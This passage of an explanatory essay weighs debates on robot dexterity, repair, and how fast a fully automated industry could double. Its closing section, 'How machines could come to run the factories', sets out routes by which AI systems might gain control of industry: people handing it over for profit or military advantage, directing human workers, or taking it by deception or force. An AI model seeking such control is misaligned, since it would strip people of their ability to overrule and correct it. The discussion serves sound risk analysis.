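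The hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip in time. Muscles and tendons also provide information about force. Robot hands have nothing comparable, and Brooks argues that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most factory robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups.

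Brooks also thinks robots cannot learn dexterity from the data companies are collecting. Figure and Tesla have announced that they will train their humanoids on videos of people doing manual tasks. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. AI learned to transcribe speech and recognise pictures after engineers had spent decades developing ways to record, transmit and play back sound and images. No such technology exists for touch, though some researchers are working on the problem. At MIT, for example, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached, and the robot's touch sensors record what happens as the person guides it. Brooks calls this a step forward but a long way from capturing everything a human hand does.

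He acknowledges that he has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. But he has also built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, disagrees. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that robots lack good control rather than good hardware, because even crude hands can do skilled work when a person controls them. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote control for underwater construction and surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are just two rigid fingers operated by a cable. Binder thinks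 that AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could provide the control that robots lack.

The match videos also offer some support for Binder. The woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, and a machine that took 28 seconds instead of seven could make up for it by working longer hours. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, and someone wearing a split hook can likewise feel the pull of the cable. The operators in Binder's examples had also handled objects all their lives, so they knew roughly what would happen if something slipped. The examples show that a hand can be useful without 17,000 receptors, but they don't show that an AI could learn the same judgement without data on touch.

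Binder and Brooks are partly talking about different things. Brooks criticises how companies currently train humanoids. Binder asks what would follow if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, and he says current systems are not close to that. The failure of every humanoid company that trains its robots on video would not refute his position.

The results from Bagherieh and colleagues favour Binder on the tasks they tested. A general-purpose model controlled the arms far more reliably than specialist systems, so poor control caused much of the earlier failure. But twelve tasks are a tiny sample of manual work, and success at them is weak evidence that a robot could handle a cable that a worker can reach but not see.

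Robot hands are also improving. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has produced more than 15,000 jointed robot hands and claims its newest model is the industry's first with touch sensing over its whole surface. The touch sensing would address part of Brooks's complaint if it works as advertised. He would also want to know how long the fingers last under load and whether anyone can turn the signals into useful training data.

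Redesigning tools and equipment could also avoid some of the difficulty. Binder points out that a robot does not need to grip a drill if the drill is part of its arm. Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, even if people had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. This helps an economy that has years to rebuild its equipment, but it would help much less if people vanished while most of the equipment was still designed for human fingers.

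### Batteries, wear and repair

Lee thinks even a robot with good hands and software could fail for more ordinary reasons. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. His numbers are illustrations, not measurements, but a robot can succeed in a demonstration without being a dependable worker.

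Lee's example is Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunches on pavements. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where they seemed to work well, and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown since then, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that the business was not very profitable because people still had to maintain them.

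The effect of breakdowns on a population of robots depends on two quantities. Let *H* be the number of hours a robot works between breakdowns and *R* the number of hours another robot needs to repair it. The share of all robot labour that goes into repairs is then

R / H

Suppose each robot works 20 hours a day and breaks down once a week, after 140 hours. A robot working at 40 per cent of human speed would need 20 hours for a repair that takes a technician eight. Repairs would then use up 14 per cent of the robots' labour, a large but tolerable share. If the robots broke down every 20 hours, repairs would take all their time.

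Spare parts could be the harder problem. If each robot broke down once a week, 100,000 robots would need 5.2 million repairs a year, and many of those would require a factory to make a new motor, gear or sensor. Lee says that if AIs needed only a thousand robots, they could manage with such fragile ones by constantly repairing or replacing them, but he thinks they would need tens of millions.

Batteries wear out too. UBTech says each of the Walker S3's two batteries will last 3,000 charges. If one charge lasted two hours and the robot worked around the clock, each battery would go through six charges a day and reach its limit in 500 days. A factory would mainly need a supply of new batteries, since UBTech's demonstration robots can already swap their own. A robot on a power line or in a mine would also have to get back to a charger before its battery ran out.

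Factories can avoid many of these problems with machines that have no legs or batteries. Lee notes that a simpler robot can often do 90 per cent of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, and is easier to repair. It only needs a person to set a box of parts beside it, which is one reason he expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time.

AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, but it told Global Times that long-term maintenance was one of several challenges entirely separate from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Many of those robots are less than a year old, so AgiBot can't yet know how they will age.

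### The last few tasks

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a typical manual job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production with people and machines together. Binder thinks growth would hardly slow even if some tasks were hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to the one that remained. Production could then grow 20-fold before companies needed more workers.

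If humans still have to do a fraction *h* of the original labour per unit of output, the same workforce can support 1/*h* times as much output. With 5 per cent left, output can grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, and with 1 per cent left, 100-fold. Beyond that point, output can grow only as fast as the workforce, unless *h* falls further. Binder thinks someone would probably have found a way to automate the remaining tasks by the time the economy had grown 20-fold.

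If automation cuts the labour a mine needs from 1,000 workers to 50, the other 950 can staff 19 more mines like it. The same 1,000 workers then produce 20 times as much ore. Binder is right that the leftover tasks did not prevent growth. Lee is also right that people would remain necessary. If the machines depend on the work of the 50 people at each mine, losing those 1,000 workers now stops 20 mines instead of one.

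The calculation assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. Someone who used to carry boxes would need years of training to repair a lithography machine, at least without an AI to guide them. Workers must also live near the remaining jobs or be willing to move, and 20 mines need people in 20 places. Growth could therefore stall at sites that need rare skills, well before the 20-fold limit.

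Whether a factory could run without people depends on why people still do the remaining tasks. A company may employ someone to carry parts only because the wage is lower than the cost of a robot. If that person disappeared, the cost would no longer matter, and a robot could do the work slowly, provided a suitable one was already on the site.

Other tasks may be impossible for any robot. How long the machines can run without people then depends on how often those tasks come up. If only a person can clear a jam that occurs every few hours, the line stops the same day, but if the task is rewinding a large transformer that fails once in 30 years, the machines have much longer to learn it. The figure of 95 or 99 per cent measures how much labour remains, not how soon the machines would stop without it.

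### What Cotra and Lee expect

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and might exist within five. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably keep running and growing for centuries. Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with a chance below 10 per cent that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never does.

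Cotra and Lee disagree most about how much the bodies matter. Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoids are not very useful yet because their "brains" are poor. If so, better AI could use the robots companies already produce. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects it to have too few capable bodies to control. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or billion robots needed once someone has a prototype with all the relevant abilities of a person. For comparison, if humanoid production started at 50,000 a year and doubled every year, it would take 11 years to reach 100 million a year.

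Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate such a trend once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but he did not think reliability improves in the same way. Ten years ago, he said, the self-driving car company Waymo had software that handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when the software would reach 99.99 per cent.

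Cotra and Lee would watch many of the same things over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the problem is knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would look at how many humanoids there are, what they can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

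Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the work in chip factories and power stations as a warning sign, whatever the robots look like. Lee treats humanoids as the warning sign. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping the jobs that are hardest to automate. If companies could substitute humanoids for people in a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so.

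The 2026 shipments should move Lee a little towards Cotra's view, since makers delivered at least twice as many humanoids in nine months as in all of 2025. But fewer than one in five of those shipped in the first half of the year went to factories or warehouses. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from theme parks and pharmacies, which is little evidence of whether humanoids could work in mines or on power lines. Bagherieh and colleagues' results support Cotra's view on control. On repairability, which Lee cares about most, neither Lee nor Cotra will have much evidence until companies publish how often their robots break down and who repairs them.

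## How fast a fully automated industry could double

Several researchers have calculated how fast industry could grow once machines do all the work. They assume full automation from the start, so their results don't show whether or when it will happen. One reader, commenting on the podcast interview in Moorhouse (2026), thinks Binder's calculations show that explosive growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online essays, Binder argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

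### A factory's output and a robot's wages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two rough estimates in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note. Both assume today's physical technology and cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, but Binder's tables put all private productive capital in the United States at about $27 trillion, so the unit must be trillions.) If they made only buildings and equipment for more factories, they would need about two years to produce as much as they already had. That assumes the new equipment stands idle until all of it is complete. If each machine started work as soon as it was built, the capital would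 grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But robots would cost less than workers and could run the factories day and night. Davidson and Hadshar also think that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

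The second estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

The number of robots would double more slowly than that, for two reasons. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will go on making robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, their work would have to cover the cost of a whole new factory in that year, so each robot's share would be ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Both problems are smaller if doubling takes about two years. In that time a robot does $480,000 worth of work, nearly five times its original cost,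 while its share of the factory's cost is five times what it is today. Davidson and Hadshar also allow for savings on human engineers and managers, which brings their estimate to about a year again, but they trust this method less than the first.

The time a robot takes to pay for itself doesn't determine how fast an automated industry could double. A wage measures what a worker is worth while workers are scarce, and a billion robots would drive it down. A robot's earnings also can't buy another robot unless there are mines, mills and factories to make one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but his automated economy takes about a year to double because the mines, mills and factories have to double too.

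*The Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time of a fully automated industry at about a year in one passage and "a few years" in another. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

### Growth with a single good

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate counts the capital of manufacturers but not of the mines, power stations and railways that supply them. Binder includes these by using input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from the others. Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the tables with von Neumann's method for finding the fastest steady rate at which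 an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, known as the von Neumann growth rate.

The idea is easiest to see in an economy with only one good, which serves as both raw material and equipment. Let *a* be the amount used up in making one unit, *k* the amount of equipment needed to make one unit a year, and *d* the fraction of the equipment that wears out each year. Out of each unit produced, *a* goes back in as raw material and *dk* replaces worn equipment. The remainder, 1 − *a* − *dk*, can become new equipment. Raising output by one unit a year takes *k* of it, so the growth rate is

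g = (1 − a − dk) / k

With a = 0.45, k = 1 and d = 0.06, this gives g = 0.49 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g = 0.69 / 0.49 = 1.4 years.

The result depends heavily on *k*. If each unit of output needed twice as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.215 a year and doubling would take 3.2 years. If the machines ran for twice as many hours, *k* would be 0.5, growth would rise to 1.04 a year and the economy would double in eight months. Growth would still be 0.98 if the extra hours made the machines wear out twice as fast. Working hours therefore make a large difference in Binder's results too.

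### The fastest-growing mix of industries

With more than one industry, growth also depends on how the economy divides its equipment among them. Suppose there are only two, machine shops and steelworks. Each new machine takes half a tonne of steel. One machine in a machine shop can build one machine a year, and two machines in a steelworks can make one tonne of steel a year.

An economy with 200 machines grows fastest if it divides them equally between steelworks and machine shops. In a year, the 100 in the steelworks make 50 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the 100 in the machine shops to build 100 new machines. Ignoring wear, the growth rate is 0.5 a year. Putting 150 machines in either place would halve that rate. With 150 in the steelworks, the 50 in the machine shops could build only 50 new machines, and two thirds of the steel would be left over. With 150 in the machine shops, there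 would be only enough steel for 50 new machines.

Binder does this for 398 industries, using American tables for 2017. For each industry he needs three lists per dollar of output: the goods it uses up, the buildings and equipment it must have, and the part of those that wears out in a year. In principle, one can pick a growth rate and check whether any mix of industries would produce enough of every good to sustain it. Many mixes work at low rates, but fewer do as the rate rises, until only one is left at the maximum rate. In that mix, every industry grows at the same pace, and no good is left over or runs short. Computers can find the maximum rate and the mix together by solving an eigenvalue problem.

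According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery would make up 17.1 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 1.1 per cent in the American one. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, while making robots would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Such an economy would produce hardly anything for people to consume, and its growth rate would not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

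### A year, more or less

Binder starts with free labour and then adds one cost at a time. In his "emergency" case, every plant works around the clock, as in a war, but stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. In the continuous case, no plant ever stops, which is a theoretical maximum. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two.

| What the calculation includes | Emergency: growth per year (doubling time) | Continuous: growth per year (doubling time) |
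|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Building delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Each row includes the costs above it. Binder's main result is the fourth row, with doubling times of 1.2 years and nine months.

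**Robots and computing** slow growth very little at the prices Binder assumes. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it can work around the clock. A server with eight processors and its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and provides enough computing to replace the thinking of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 rests on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Higher prices would slow growth more. In the emergency case in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, before delays and poorer ores, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to a year and a half. Binder's table therefore doesn't support the statement in his August 2026 essay that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly.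 Growth would still be fast, but the difference matters if the first capable robots are expensive, slow or quick to break.

**Building delays** matter more in a fast-growing economy. Steel that sits in a half-built factory for a year could instead have gone into a machine that started work within a week and helped to double the stock of machines by the end of that year. In the one-good example, a one-year delay between making equipment and using it would cut growth from 0.49 to 0.35 a year and lengthen the doubling time from 1.4 to 2.0 years. With the same delay, doubling the machines' productivity would raise growth only to 0.56, because the delay would then limit growth more than productivity does.

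Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six for buildings. Materials go into a building gradually and wait on average about half the construction time, so a six-month delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average delay for buildings were two years, growth in the emergency case would be below 0.5 even without poorer ores.

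How much people would consume is harder to predict than any of this. The table's last row uses a standard economic model of saving. Binder also gives a simpler estimate, that an economy reinvesting half its output would double in 20 months. He expects rivalry between countries to keep investment high. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

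Other rich countries give similar results to the United States. Binder ran a coarser version of the calculation for 18 of them, assuming free labour and current working hours, and set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. Growth rates for the rest ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, so even Germany's industry would double in under two years. All these results use the same method, so any mistake in it would affect them all.

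### Getting there from today's economy

The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. The United States produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the transition to that mix using a simplified set of 71 industries, with a planner deciding at every moment which ones to expand. In his main scenarios, people keep consuming as much as they do now and the rest of the output goes into growth.

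Machinery and metals double within months in this model because they make up only a small part of today's economy. Energy takes much longer because power stations and grids need a lot of capital, and energy is already a large industry, so the planner has little spare capacity to redirect. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of progress.

| Years until energy output reaches | 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
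|---|---|---|---|
| Current working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency working hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These times leave out building delays. With half of all output saved and an average delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency working hours, and the second takes another 2.3 years. Across the combinations Binder finds plausible, the first doubling takes four to five years. By the second or third doubling, the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix and grows at nearly the maximum rate.

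The planner could also dismantle houses, shops and offices to build factories, but this would save at most a few months, because people are still using most of those buildings and a house contains little that a steelworks needs.

In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of national output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 per cent, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1 per cent. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because most of the sector's investment soon comes from its own output.

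All of these timelines start on the day AI can do every job in industry. Davidson and Hadshar expect the early stages to involve a great deal of human work, as does Binder. Binder thinks investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise at first and factories might employ more people.

In the emergency scenario, there are more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with a 2025 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, which examined the supply chains for robot components. Epoch estimated that manufacturers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. It also found that production of more established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months.

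Epoch's projection would require humanoid shipments to keep growing for four more years roughly as fast as they did between 2025 and 2026. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. If the full-year total were 55,000, output would have to double about every seven months to reach 5 million in 2030, and about every six months to reach 15 million. Shipments of established kinds of robot grew more slowly. Binder's figure is also for robots that can replace a worker, which few of the humanoids shipped in 2026 could do.

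### Chips and other parts hidden in an average

Advanced chips are the most obvious potential bottleneck for the whole system. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts ASML's output at about 65 EUV machines a year, with 12 to 18 months between order and delivery. It argues that AI engineers could not speed this up much without robots, because grinding the optics and assembling the machines is physical work that takes time, and the specialised suppliers have their own limits.

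A reader of Binder's essays also suspected that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year would be hard with current technology. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, and that enlarging the industry could make up for long lead times. If the economy doubles every year, it will be 2.8 times as large when a machine with an 18-month lead time arrives as it was when the machine was ordered. ASML and its suppliers would therefore have to start 2.8 times as many machines as the economy needed at the time, which would be expensive for them but a small burden on everyone else.

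The reader wasn't satisfied, because this assumes that more money can quickly expand a very complex industry. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. Another participant suggested that production of older chips would be much easier to scale up than production of chips that need EUV machines. Older chips would help with motors and sensors, but less with the AI itself unless it could run on less advanced processors.

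The difficulty goes beyond chips, because an input-output table records each industry's sales in dollars, as if the industry made a single product. Suppose an industry sells $99 million of ordinary bearings and $1 million of a special bearing that only one workshop can make. In the model, doubling the industry's capital doubles the output of both. If the workshop needs five years to train its successor, the table leaves out that delay, even though it holds up every machine that uses the special bearing. Binder's figures for capital are coarser still. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so he has to assume that every detailed industry within a group needs the same capital per dollar of output.

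Binder tested whether the level of detail matters. Reducing the American table from 398 industries to 45 lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.54 a year. He had only 45 industries for the other rich countries, so he infers that finer tables would probably raise their results by a similar factor. This is fair for averages, but no table based on sales can reveal a part that is cheap today but slow to multiply.

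Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy. In effect, he assumes that American industry could make the goods it now imports, such as ASML's machines and TSMC's most advanced chips, by the methods it uses for its own most similar products. All his results therefore depend on the assumption of full closure for the whole economy.

Some economists think bottlenecks like these will keep growth moderate. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" limit explosive growth. In models of this kind, an economy's output depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back the rest. Binder's answer, that workers freed from other jobs can do the remaining tasks, doesn't help when the missing input is a machine. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether every essential task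 and part can be automated, which both one-year estimates assume.

### Flimsier machines and older methods

Binder assumes that industry keeps using the methods of 2017, with robots in place of people. He calls his estimate conservative partly because it leaves out inventions that AI might make. Trammell and Korinek conclude from economic models that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it unless production were automated too.

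The industrial methods of 2017 suit an economy where labour is expensive and growth is slow. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for existing methods that would suit robots better. The adjustment he trusts most is to remove what industry buys only because it employs people, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. With the shortest building delays he considers achievable, this change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of nine and a half months.

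He would also make equipment less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over the 30-year life of a machine, so most of that life is worth very little. In the one-good formula, if equipment takes 20 per cent less material but wears out twice as fast, *k* falls to 0.8, *d* rises to 0.12, and growth increases from 0.49 to 0.57.

Older production methods may allow even faster growth. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery is a poor investment when labour is expensive, but a good one when robots do the work for about 8 per cent of a wage. Binder allowed his model to use methods from any of five years for 97 goods that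 had changed little enough to compare. Combined with his other adjustments, this gave growth rates of up to 1.84 a year. His central range is one to two a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

These faster results deserve less confidence than the original one. Someone would have to build a 1947 steel mill again, and a list of what the mill bought is not enough to do that. Binder is unsure how far engineers could cut the durability of each kind of equipment, and he compares many of the older goods by inflation-adjusted sales, not by weight or number. His adjustments show that the methods of 2017 are probably not the fastest available, but they don't account for the hidden bottlenecks, which could make even the original estimate too high.

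### Oil, copper and sunlight

Growth at this speed would use up the best natural resources within years. The effect on the growth rate depends on how much more equipment it takes to extract the rest.

Metals are a smaller problem than energy. Iron is so plentiful that mining ten times as much would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. Copper is scarcer. The ore miners dig contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that miners would then have to use ore with as little as 0.37 per cent copper. He estimates that a tenfold economy would lower that to about 0.15 per cent and need 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are scattered through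 ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Mining is a small industry, so even these increases would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, but some rarer elements are harder to replace, such as the dysprosium needed for heat-resistant motor magnets. If demand for dysprosium rose to five to ten times today's level, producers might have to mine 50 to 100 times as much other rare-earth material as dysprosium.

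Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder calculates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than is left. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An industry that had to stop burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly. In the emergency case, before accounting for building delays, growth falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at the costs projected for 2030. At 2023 costs, the solar version grows at 0.37 a year and takes almost two years to double. Four hours of storage would not last the night, as one reader pointed out and Binder agreed. His main result of 0.59 includes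 a much smaller allowance for energy, so it is too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder puts the doubling time of an all-electric economy closer to two years than one.

Davidson and Hadshar expect people or machines to find ways around shortages, because resource limits have never capped economic growth. A reader replied that for most of history, people lived close to the limit of what their land could feed. The disagreement matters more for how long the doublings can continue than for the first few. A tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings. At 14 months each, an economy growing at full speed would go from today's copper ores to nearly the poorest usable ones in about four years. By then it would need substitutes or better technology to keep growing.

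### Fruit flies, rats and solar panels

Doubling times would also shorten as the technology improved. Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. In most industries they looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. For robots, they expect the growth rate to double after one to five doublings. Growth would then accelerate until it reached a physical limit.

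Davidson and Hadshar look at animals to guess where the limit on doubling speed might be. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can behave in fairly complicated ways. At 29°C, a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a population doubles in a day or so. Rats are stronger and cleverer, and they take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

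A reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible replicator, just as it did not produce an animal as fast as the fastest vehicles. Flies and rats show that complicated machines can multiply quickly, but a fruit fly starts with sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while an industrial system has to start with rock. Industry also needs high temperatures, long-distance transport and materials that no animal produces.

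The experience curves are an even weaker guide. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. Extending the curves to that number gives a doubling time of a few days under their most cautious assumption, a few hours under the middle one and less than a second under the boldest. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so at least that last curve must stop holding long before then.

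Smaller machines might also multiply faster. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast in equipment one fifth the size. Assuming this speedup, round-the-clock work and less durable equipment, he estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't speed up like this, and that the small factories would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

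Energy sets a firmer limit. A solar panel's *energy payback time*, T, is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can grow at a rate of at most 1/T, so it needs at least 0.69 × T to double. Today's silicon panels have a payback time of about a year in large solar farms, so an industry powered by them could not double in much less than eight months, even if everything else it did required no energy.

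But much of the material in a panel only helps it last 25 years outdoors. Binder has sketched a version that only has to last one year, a thin plastic film with light-absorbing layers of perovskite, stapled to the ground. With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the whole system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, he calculates that it could double in 16 days at best.

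The design depends on technology that nobody has used on a large scale. Laboratories have tested the catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours, not a year. The panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of the world's power supply, unless engineers changed the recipe or extracted iodine from seawater. The 16-day estimate covers only the power system. Vehicles, robots and chips need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing. Binder thinks they could well be slower to multiply, but he has no comparable estimate for them.

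## How machines could come to run the factories

An automated industry that doubled every year would still belong to someone. A manager can run a steelworks for twenty years without controlling it, because the owners can dismiss the manager or close the works. AI systems would control a factory only if they decided what it made and people could no longer overrule them. People might give them that power for profit or military advantage. AI systems might also gain it by directing human workers, or take it by deception or force. These routes can overlap, because when a government automates its army to defend itself, AI systems have more to gain by seizing it.

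### Handing over for profit and power

Competition could lead people to put machines in charge even if nobody wants that outcome. Suppose two firms design pumps with the help of AI. One has an engineer check each change, which takes a working day, while the other lets the AI make changes unchecked. If a new pump needs 100 changes, one after another, the firm that checks them reaches the market almost five months later. It may have to drop the checks to stay in business, even if its engineers think they are worthwhile.

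Davidson and Hadshar describe larger incentives in *The Industrial Explosion*. Cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort that only the very rich have now. It could also produce new weapons, which rival states would compete to develop.

In forecasting that the makers of AI and its chips would automate within a couple of years, Cotra assumes that their industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology. She also thinks AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to automate. Lee's counterexample is Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build more of them and get approval to use them. Waymo's taxis drive among the public, so they are a better guide to power lines and lorries, which AI also needs, than to robots inside factories.

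Military competition adds to the pressure. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Binder notes that such a country would need no workers to make its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could outgun a much larger one. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build powerful AI but win the industrial race that follows. If they could, even the country with the best AI would feel pressure to automate its factories.

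This kind of handover could leave a few people in control. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A state with automated factories and an automated army would need its citizens much less, like a state that lives off oil revenue.

It could also leave AI systems in control. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers a future point when people would only get in the way of producing chips, power and everything else AI runs on. By then, she expects every country to rely entirely on an automated military, and thinks AI systems could easily take over the world "if they wanted to". They would not have to build an army in secret, because governments would already have built automated ones. Her argument doesn't show that AI systems would want to take over.

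### Whether a ban would only move the factories

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the spread of robots but thinks it would be very hard to stop. If one American state banned them, the factories and their profits would go to the state next door. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Countries would always be tempted to allow the robots, because any country that did would be much richer within a few years.

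This argument is convincing for a ban in one American state, since a firm that moved to a neighbouring state could still buy the same chips and machines, but less so for a ban by the countries that supply them. Binder says an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere", but its builders would first have to import whatever they could not yet make. For example, only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China by withholding export licences. A few governments could use similar export controls against a country that defied a ban.

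That control would last only until the country could make everything it needed. The supplier countries would also have to obey the ban, although they would be in the best position to profit from breaking it. Controls on AI models are harder to enforce than controls on large machines, because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Binder mentions that the United States has still tried them, temporarily restricting exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

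### What company leaders say they want to build

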